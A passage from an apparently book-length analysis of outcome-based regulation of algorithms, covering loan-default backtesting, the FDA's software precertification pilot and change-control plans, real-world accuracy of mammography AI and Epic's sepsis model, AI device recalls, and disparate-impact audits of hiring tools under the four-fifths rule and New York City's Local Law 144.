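Backtesting, which compares predictions with outcomes, works best with many independent outcomes. Loan defaults arrive slowly, and they cluster because a recession hits many borrowers at once.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers. In nine years out of ten, 0.5% of them default, and in the tenth, a recession, 5.5% do. The long-run average is 1%:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

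A model that predicts a 0.5% default rate understates the average risk by half, but it will look accurate in any run of years without a recession. If each year independently has a 10% chance of recession, the chance of five years without one is 59% (0.9⁵). A bank can therefore hold too little capital for years while its model appears accurate.

When the recession comes, 55 borrowers default instead of the predicted 5. The backtest fails only after the bank has taken the losses and must raise new capital, when investors are least willing to provide it. The failure doesn't prove that the model was bad, because a model with the correct average of 1% would have predicted only 10 defaults. Supervisors would need data from several recessions to tell the two models apart, and by then the bank would probably have changed its models and its customers.

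The traffic-light test has a milder version of this weakness. Its probabilities assume that trading days are independent, but large losses tend to cluster in a crisis. A bank can go from green to red within weeks, after a long calm period in which the test revealed little.

Comparing banks' estimates for loans to the same company avoids much of the difficulty, because a recession affects the company equally whichever bank makes the prediction. A supervisor can use the same method to find a bank whose estimates are unusually low without waiting for a wave of defaults, but it won't work if all the banks are similarly overoptimistic.

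## The FDA's attempt to certify software companies instead of products

Like the supervisors who approved German banks' models, the FDA considered relying on a company's procedures. In 2017 it began a pilot to test whether it could certify companies that develop medical software well and then ask for less evidence about each product. It ended the pilot five years later without certifying any companies. The FDA still reviews products one at a time, but it now lets companies get its agreement to some future changes in advance.

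### How the FDA clears software

US law puts medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need. Most class I devices need no FDA review before sale, while class III devices generally need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. Most software that helps doctors read scans is in class II and reaches the market through 510(k) clearance.

To get clearance, a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must provide data showing that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low to moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. The FDA then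 creates a new type of device, often with "special controls" that every later product of that type must meet.

A company whose software flags possible fractures on X-rays would typically test it on X-rays that radiologists have already labelled. It would report the share of fractures the software found (sensitivity) and the share of normal X-rays the software did not flag (specificity). It might add a study of doctors reading X-rays with and without the software. Its submission to the FDA also covers how the company designed and tested the code, what could go wrong, and cybersecurity.

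Clearance is a form of authorization that uses outcome metrics, but the pass mark is usually relative to the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison. If the predicate found 90% of fractures with 88% specificity, a product that scores 91% and 89% has an easy case. One that scores 94% and 80% finds more fractures but raises many more false alarms, so the FDA has to judge whether it is as safe and effective. The comparison is also less exact when the two companies tested on different X-rays.

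A company normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits hardware better than software. Bakul Patel, who led the FDA's digital health work, argued that a traditional device may take years to change, while software may need updating every month or week (Al-Faruque, 2022, *Outgoing CDRH digital health chief*).

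### The Precertification pilot

The FDA's alternative had four steps:

1. **Excellence appraisal.** FDA staff would assess the company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture". A company that passed would get one of two levels of certification, depending on its experience.
2. **Review determination.** The FDA and the company would decide how much review each product needed. The FDA hoped that certified companies could eventually sell lower-risk products without any.
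3. **Streamlined review.** The FDA would examine the evidence specific to the product and skip what it had already seen in the appraisal.
4. **Monitoring after release.** The company would keep sharing data on its own performance and on how its products worked in use.

Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because a law on government paperwork requires agencies to get White House approval before asking ten or more people or firms the same questions.

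The appraisals took three to four days. Pear's chief medical officer, Yuri Maricich, described one in *Q&A*, an interview with Muoio for the news site MobiHealthNews. Ordinary FDA audits check whether a company follows its quality procedures. This one also covered Pear's clinical expertise, the data it used to make decisions, and how it learned from problems.

From the appraisals, public comments and published research, the FDA collected more than 250 measures that companies use to track their software. It sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, user adherence, regression testing (checking that a change hasn't broken something else), releases, rollbacks, services and security. These are some of the examples that the FDA gave in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), its final report:

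| Category | Example of a measure |
|---|---|
| Complaints | Complaints in a period, divided by units sold |
| Defects | Share of fixed defects that stayed fixed |
| User adherence | Share of products sold that users activated |
| Releases | Failed deployments in the past 30 days |
| Rollbacks | Time a product was unavailable while the company restored an older version |

Measures like these could reveal a company that ships broken updates or ignores complaints. They are much less likely to reveal software that runs reliably but misses tumours, because the doctor and patient may not know there is anything to complain about. The FDA acknowledged part of this problem in *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), reporting that it had found measures of usability and risk management easily but had more trouble finding measures of health benefit.

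The measures weren't comparable either, because companies used different terms and formulas for similar things. A 2% defect rate at one company might not mean the same as 2% at another. The FDA planned in 2020 to model thresholds for excellence, but its final report offered the measures as examples and set no pass mark.

### How the FDA tested the idea

The first test used submissions the FDA had already reviewed. Staff pulled out the parts that would remain in a streamlined review, added a mock summary of an excellence appraisal, and asked experienced reviewers whether they could reach a decision. The FDA reported in mid-2019 that the reviewers generally said they could.

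That result is weaker than it sounds, because the staff based the mock appraisal on visits to the pilot companies and on public comments and did not assess the particular company behind each submission. The test could show that the paperwork was sufficient for a decision, but not that a good appraisal predicts a good product. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents device companies, also objected on the website of his firm, Epstein Becker & Green, that the FDA had repackaged information companies already submitted.

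The second test was better designed. The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) describes the plan. A company would be appraised and also file an ordinary submission. One team would see only the appraisal material and the streamlined package, with the rest of the submission masked. If it couldn't decide, it could ask to unmask specific items. The FDA would make its official decision from the full submission and compare the two reviews.

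Pear's Somryst, an app-based treatment for chronic insomnia, was the first new product to go through both the precertification review and the ordinary one. Maricich told Muoio that a separate, blinded group had handled the precertification review. The FDA cleared Somryst through the ordinary process in 2020, but it published only general findings and did not report how the two reviews compared.

The FDA also did not say how many submissions it tested. In its 2020 update it referred to "select" submissions, and in its final report it said that few devices were available. Lenz (2020) noted in *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update*, a law firm blog post, that it was also unclear how many companies had joined beyond the original nine.

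In its 2020 update, the FDA thought it could do the appraisals largely from remote evidence. The findings on the reviews were less encouraging, because reviewers varied in which masked items they needed to reach a result comparable to the ordinary process. The FDA therefore couldn't yet say what a streamlined package should leave out.

The 2022 report was more pessimistic and qualified the early success. It found that reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or a detailed account of the appraisal. Summaries in between "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who hadn't seen an appraisal. The first appraisals also had no preset criteria, so their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

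The report's main conclusion was that the FDA needed to do more work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. For moderate-risk devices as a whole, an appraisal couldn't replace product-specific review of clinical performance and cybersecurity. The FDA also concluded that the programme wasn't practical without new legislation.

### Three explanations

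The shortage of cases is a real problem, and a simple calculation shows how serious it could be. Suppose the FDA had run ten pairs of reviews and they had all agreed. The true rate of disagreement could still have been as high as 26%, because at that rate ten agreements in a row would happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The choice of companies made this worse. In its test plan, the FDA said that a high correlation between company excellence and product excellence would support the idea. Measuring that correlation requires some badly run companies, which are unlikely to volunteer for an FDA inspection of their culture. The FDA also planned to find more test cases among products it had already authorized. Those could show whether good products pass a shorter review, but not whether bad ones fail it.

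Legal limits explain why the FDA couldn't launch the programme. It had no power to require the extra data, and it had limited any formal use of the new approach to De Novo requests. Special controls that included the appraisal would have applied to every later product of the same type, including those from companies outside the pilot. Patel told Al-Faruque that the FDA knew from the beginning that it couldn't fully carry out the idea under existing law. But the FDA could run the mock reviews without new powers because they did not affect any official decision, so the law only partly explains why the tests showed so little.

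The third possibility is that the link between company quality and product safety is too weak. The final report lists as a premise that rigorous development processes produce safe and effective software. That is plausible for crashes and security holes but more doubtful for a diagnostic algorithm. A careful company can still train its software on scans from hospitals whose patients or machines differ from those elsewhere, and only a test of the product would reveal the problem.

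The pilot didn't measure how strong the link is between a company's appraisal and its products' performance, so it can't have refuted the idea. Even so, I doubt a larger trial would produce better results, at least for clinical accuracy. The FDA itself said that future product reviews should concentrate on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other information that an appraisal can't supply, and adding more companies and passing a new law wouldn't change that.

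A certificate for a company also says little about a product that changes hands. Pear went bankrupt in 2023, and another company bought Somryst.

### What supporters and critics concluded

Supporters thought the pilot had done its job of finding out what a better system would need. *MedCon*, from the news service of RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, covered a 2022 conference at which Boston Scientific's Damien McPhillips called the programme "fabulous" and said the appraisal had left his teams feeling empowered. Szymon Perkowski of the data company BetterOmics said engineers and usability staff had answered the FDA's questions directly, where normally one quality manager would do most of the talking. Citeline's opinion piece *Digital Health Precertification* argued that the pilot had shown the need for assessments of whole systems.

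The final report partly supports this. The FDA learned more from measures of how well a company's processes worked than from the written procedures alone. It also found that some information about development applies to all of a company's products, so reviewers needn't read it again for each one. That is a good reason to remove duplicate paperwork, which the FDA could do without removing the product test.

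Thompson was much harsher, saying in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) that the FDA had wasted years on a programme it should have known it lacked the authority to run. The approach also favours established companies, which have long records to show an appraiser, over start-ups with one good product. In *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, Lenz (2022) suggested that the FDA may have confirmed the need for premarket review of class II devices. She added that a detailed appraisal report could be as burdensome to write as the documents it replaced.

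### Quality rules since 2026

The FDA already had rules about how device companies run themselves, and the pilot's principles overlapped heavily with them. Since February 2026 these rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices. Manufacturers must control their designs, check their suppliers, investigate complaints and correct the causes of defects. These management-based rules apply alongside product review.

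According to the FDA Law Blog, inspectors can now read a company's management reviews, internal audits and supplier audits, which earlier inspections did not cover. This should make it easier for them to tell whether a company acts on the problems it discovers. But it also gives managers more reason to make internal audits less frank, the incentive that Coglianese and Lazer described, because they know the FDA may read them.

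### Change plans agreed in advance

The other surviving idea, the predetermined change control plan, deals directly with frequent updates. In the plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the product, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

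The FDA had proposed this approach for AI devices in a 2019 discussion paper that drew on the Precertification model. Thompson preferred it to precertification because he thought the FDA could use much of it under existing law, and he said the agency had already approved several products on that basis. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, including the power to set performance requirements for the changes.

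In a hypothetical plan for software that flags bleeding on head scans, the company may retrain the software to work with a third manufacturer's scanners, but may not extend it to children or to another condition. Each new version must be tested on 500 scans with bleeding and 1,000 without, none of them used in training, with three radiologists deciding the correct answers. Each version must meet all three limits below. For the first two, the company uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, to allow for luck in the choice of scans.

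| Test | Pass mark | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, lower end of interval | 90% | 91.9% (470 of 500 found) | 93.8% (478 of 500 found) |
| Normal scans correctly left alone, lower end of interval | 88% | 88.7% (905 of 1,000) | 89.2% (910 of 1,000) |
| Bleeds found on the new scanners | 88% | 90% (72 of 80) | 85% (68 of 80) |

The company can release version A and must record the results. Version B is better overall but fails on the new scanners, so the company has to keep the old version, try again, or make a new submission.

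Without the limits, the company could follow every step of the procedure and still release a worse product. The procedure keeps it from meeting the limits by testing on easy scans or on scans the software had already seen. The company proposes the limits, as it would under the testing duty in Article 9 of the EU AI Act, but here the regulator has to accept them first.

The third limit is also the easiest to pass by luck, because it depends on only 80 scans. A version that really finds 85% of bleeds on the new scanners would pass about 22% of the time. If the company built three such versions and tested each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 53%:

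1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.53

A good plan would therefore require more scans from the new machines and limit the number of attempts, or at least make the company report failed ones. It would also require checks after release, since software that passes a test on selected scans may not perform as well in hospitals.

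## Medical AI after clearance: test accuracy and results in hospitals

In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks possible breast cancers on mammograms. It had performed well on test images, and American clinics came to use it on most screening mammograms, but a study of more than 600,000 mammograms later found no benefit. A newer AI system did much better in a Swedish randomised trial. A sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals used without FDA review missed two-thirds of cases at the hospital that checked it. Researchers learned how well all three systems worked only by following patients to their eventual diagnosis.

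### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

Computer-aided detection marks areas of a mammogram that a radiologist might overlook, and the radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Early studies measured how many known cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. Ordinary screening is harder, because only about 5 women in every 1,000 have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on the most optimistic estimate, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To catch it, the radiologist would have to act on the one correct mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

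Radiologists used the software on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for the software's use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and it came to cost over $400 million a year.

The first large set of results from ordinary clinics was discouraging. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven facilities that adopted the software, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, but cancers found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been chance, since only 156 women screened with the software had cancer.

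Those results came from the software's first years in use, when radiologists were still learning to work with it. Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms taken from 2003 to 2009 and read by 271 radiologists. They identified cancers diagnosed within 12 months of screening by linking the women's records to cancer registries.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
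| Cancers caught (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. The optimistic estimate had assumed that the software would raise sensitivity by 20%. Radiologists working without it already caught 87% of cancers, so a 20% gain would have put sensitivity above 100%.

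Clinics chose whether to use the software, so weaker radiologists could have adopted it more often, which could have hidden a real benefit. Comparing the same radiologists with and without the software reduces this problem. The 107 who read mammograms both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. One possible reason is that radiologists pay less attention to areas the software hasn't marked, a possibility experimenters have studied directly.

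### The Swedish trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that system or to one in which AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These are a good measure of what screening missed, and nobody can improve the figure by choosing easier test images. The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

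- The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, against 1.76 in the other group.
- Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without.
- Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms.

The radiologists' reading work also fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial provides far better evidence than the FDA had for the older software, because researchers chose at random which women got AI and then waited to see who developed cancer.

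The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, though. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly meets that standard.

The increase in sensitivity also needs some interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers that screening found, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages therefore imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without:

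338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%  262 ÷ (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Many of the other extra cancers might have surfaced at the next screening or later, in which case finding them early may help. Some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

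The trial can't show why this system succeeded where the older software failed, because the AI was newer and also decided how to divide the radiologists' time. American radiologists in the Lehman study gave false alarms to more than 8% of healthy women, compared with 1.5% for the Swedish radiologists, so the same AI might also have quite different effects in an American clinic. A test of how many cancers the software marks on stored images would not measure the effects of dividing the radiologists' time differently or of using the software in a different country.

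### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). More than half of American hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the risk is high.

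Epic reported a ranking accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on the same scale as for credit models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63. Their figures for an alert threshold of 6, which Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes as within Epic's recommended range, work out as follows:

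| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Many of the patients it identified were already receiving antibiotics. It found only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

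Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis and dated its onset, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and billing practices vary. It dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. Excluding those scores matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Epic's larger sample, of 405,000 patient encounters, doesn't correct for a misleading definition.

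A regulator with a pass mark of 0.75 would therefore have passed the model on Epic's definition and failed it on Michigan's. The model's accuracy also varies by hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine other hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Results from outside tests of the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

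Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its ranking accuracy was 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with Epic's own figures, and it beat the first version at all four. Outside testing probably helped, since the new version addressed problems that earlier studies had raised. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

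Most of the new version's alerts are still false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. The score needed to reach that 60% ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. As with police face matching, a rule that set one threshold for all health systems would produce very different error rates from one to another.

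### Why the FDA had not reviewed it

The likeliest explanation is a gap in the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
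2. It works from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The Act in effect allows human review to replace authorization. A company whose model uses test results and vital signs from a patient's record can argue that the model qualifies. Epic's model did not fit the fourth condition well, because the company kept the model's workings private and clinicians have to respond to an alert quickly.

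The FDA says that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble, but it would still regulate a version that predicts trouble within 24 hours. Sepsis alerts are also still regulated, according to the CITI Program, a training provider.

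That line is less firm than it sounds, because the guidance isn't binding. The National Law Review also noted that the January 2026 revision removed most of the language that made software for urgent decisions fail the third condition automatically. Even a review might not have caught the problem, because the model would have looked reasonably accurate if the FDA had accepted Epic's definition of sepsis.

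### Recalls of AI devices

For software that does go through the FDA, recalls give some idea of how it performs afterward. A recall can mean correcting a product or withdrawing it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recall events.

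About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Part of that difference could arise because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But the risk of recall also fell over time in an estimate that allows for each device's age. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two, and less than 1% a year after that. Problems do seem to appear early, when a device is first used with ordinary patients and equipment.

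*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorization. Companies had reported clinical performance studies for only 13 of the 43.

In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also identifies missing information on clinical performance as one of the strongest predictors of a recall. This supports requiring validation studies, but it doesn't prove that they prevent failures, because a company that skips validation may be careless in other ways that a study alone would not fix.

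Recall counts also include only the problems that somebody notices, so a bad product that nobody checks has no recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another possibility is that their products have more users, which makes faults more likely to be discovered.

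Studies of whether AI devices improve patients' health are much rarer than studies of their accuracy. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that 3 of the 1,357 cleared devices had been tested on patient outcomes.

### What adverse-event reports leave out

The FDA also collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices. As a record of harm from AI, these reports are badly incomplete, because somebody has to suspect the software before they report it. When software misses a cancer, the radiologist has usually missed it too, and the diagnosis may come a year later at another hospital. The 1,709 sepsis cases that Epic's model missed would have looked like ordinary late diagnoses.

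The reports also don't record how many patients the software assessed. Ten reports could mean ten errors in 1,000 uses or in a million, so a regulator can't calculate an error rate from them or set a pass mark. Detroit's facial recognition logs, by contrast, count every search but don't show which ones led police to the wrong person.

The FDA has acknowledged that testing AI devices before sale isn't enough. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that companies evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. Performance can drift when patients, equipment or clinical practice change.

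The FDA asked hospitals and companies which measures they use after a device's launch, where they get the data, and how much deterioration triggers a closer look. It also asked how clinicians' use of a device changes its performance over time. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stressed that it was not proposing a policy change. Its questions suggest that it did not yet know which measurements hospitals could realistically supply.

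### What a hospital would have to record

An outcome rule for medical AI would need a more complete record than either recalls or adverse-event reports provide. For every patient the software assessed, the hospital would have to record:

- the software version, the alert threshold and the output, including when the software flagged nothing
- the time of the output, and what clinicians had already ordered by then
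- what they did next
- the true diagnosis, how doctors established it, and the date
- what happened to the patient, along with age, sex and race, so that an average can't hide a failure in one group

Patients the software did not flag are the easiest to leave out of follow-up. Doctors investigate the patients it does flag, so they find false alarms quickly. A hospital that follows up only flagged patients will not find the cases the software missed.

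The true diagnosis is the hardest item to obtain, for reasons that differ by disease. In breast cancer it eventually becomes fairly clear, but only after a long wait. The American researchers waited up to a year and the Swedish researchers two. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its final results in 2026. In that time a company could have updated its software several times, possibly under a change plan that the FDA had approved in advance.

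Most hospitals also see too few breast cancers to measure the sensitivity of their screening reliably on their own. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year might see 50 cancers. If its true sensitivity is 85%, its measured sensitivity in a given year could easily fall between 75% and 95%. A regulator would have to combine results from many hospitals and link them to cancer registries, as Lehman and colleagues did.

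Sepsis has the opposite problem, because cases are plentiful but their classification depends partly on what doctors did. Michigan had 2,552 cases in less than a year, enough to measure sensitivity to within about 2 percentage points, and a hospital can usually classify a case within days. But the 2026 study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, counted an infection only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it did not count sepsis that doctors never treated.

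An alert can also affect whether a case is counted as sepsis. It may prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that define the case as sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. Or it may prompt treatment early enough to prevent organ damage, so that a useful alert is counted as a false alarm. The hospitals in the 2026 study saw no significant change in their sepsis rates after switching models, which suggests that these effects were modest there, though all of them had already been using the old model's alerts.

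To limit the problem, a hospital could run new software silently for a few months before showing staff the alerts. It could also have doctors review a random sample of flagged and unflagged records without seeing the software's score. Neither step would show whether the alerts help patients. That would require a comparison group, ideally chosen at random as in Sweden, which is easiest to create before staff depend on the software. The hospitals testing Epic's second version couldn't run both models silently because they already relied on the alerts to care for patients.

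## Hiring tools: the four-fifths rule and New York City's audit law

An employer can measure part of a hiring tool's effect much sooner than a hospital can measure a diagnostic tool's, because it knows at once whom the tool selected. US agencies have compared selection rates between groups since 1978. In July 2023 New York City began requiring employers that use certain hiring software to have an outside auditor make this comparison every year and to publish the results. The law doesn't limit how large the gap can be. Researchers looked for audits from 391 employers and found 18, and the city did little to find out how many of the others should have published one.

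### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to help employers check whether a test or other screening method disadvantages a group. The employer divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass the screen, by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact.

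Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 of the men and 33 of the women:

60 ÷ 200 = 30%  33 ÷ 150 = 22%  22 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.73

The women's ratio is just below 0.8, so the employer may have to justify the tool. If the tool had passed three more women, their selection rate would have been 24% and the ratio exactly 0.8.

A gap of this size could also be luck. If men and women had the same chance of passing, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With this many applicants, a tool that treated both groups identically would produce a ratio below 0.8 for one of them about one time in five. With ten times as many applicants, it would almost never produce a ratio that low.

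Large samples create the opposite problem. If 50,000 men and 50,000 women apply and the tool passes 30% of the men and 27% of the women, the ratio is 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold. But the tool has passed 1,500 fewer women than men, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain.

Combining data from different jobs can hide a gap completely, as in this invented example:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
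|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 50 of 100 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Engineering | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 119 of 400 (29.8%) | 1.08 |

Women do worse than men in both jobs but slightly better overall, because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. Pooling jobs can also create a gap that exists in none of them.

### What a low ratio proves

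As with the effects test in lending, a low ratio is only the first step in the inquiry. The employer can still justify the tool, but it can lose the case if a fairer alternative exists. A strength test for firefighters, for example, may reject more women than men and still be lawful if the work requires that much strength.

A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out adverse impact, because under the Guidelines a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant. Employers and software companies still have good reason to aim for 0.8 to avoid scrutiny.

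The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, plans to rescind the Guidelines as part of the wider federal retreat from disparate impact. The agenda announcing this plan is a statement of intent and doesn't change the law, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal then went to the White House for review. The rescission is not yet final.

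Rescinding the Guidelines would have less effect than removing the effects test from Regulation B, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act itself in 1991. Applicants could still sue, though employers and courts would lose a shared rule of thumb. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law as one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. She argues that the right question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

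### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

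Whether the law covers a tool therefore depends on how the employer uses it. Imagine two firms that rent the same CV-scoring software but weight its score differently, a difference applicants can't see. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, the interview 30% and a written test 30%. It needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. The second gives the score and the interview 40% each and the test 20%, so it needs an audit only if it lets the score overrule its other findings.

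An employer may not use a covered tool in the city without an audit and the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). These are the main duties:

| Duty | What the employer must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two | How low a ratio may be |
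| Publication | Post a summary of the results clearly and conspicuously on its website | How the public can find every audit, since there is no central register |
| Notice | Tell candidates at least ten business days beforehand that it will use the tool, and what the tool assesses | Whether a candidate who asks for another process will get one |

Accounts of the last duty differ. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" of the tool. But *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, explains that the employer has to provide an alternative only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

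Local Law 144 sets a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that published a ratio of 0.4 would owe nothing under the law, but one with a ratio of 0.95 could owe $1,500 a day if it forgot to publish. The law is therefore a process rule about an outcome metric, and other laws determine whether the result is acceptable.

The metric can also miss disparities among the highest scorers. When a tool scores candidates without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 51% of men and 49% of women score above it, the impact ratio is 0.96. But an employer that interviews only the top tenth might interview 12% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of 0.67.

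Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city wanted to avoid misleading results from small samples, but a percentage cutoff is a poor way to do that. In a set of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough to measure the group's selection rate to within about 2 percentage points.

### Looking for the audits

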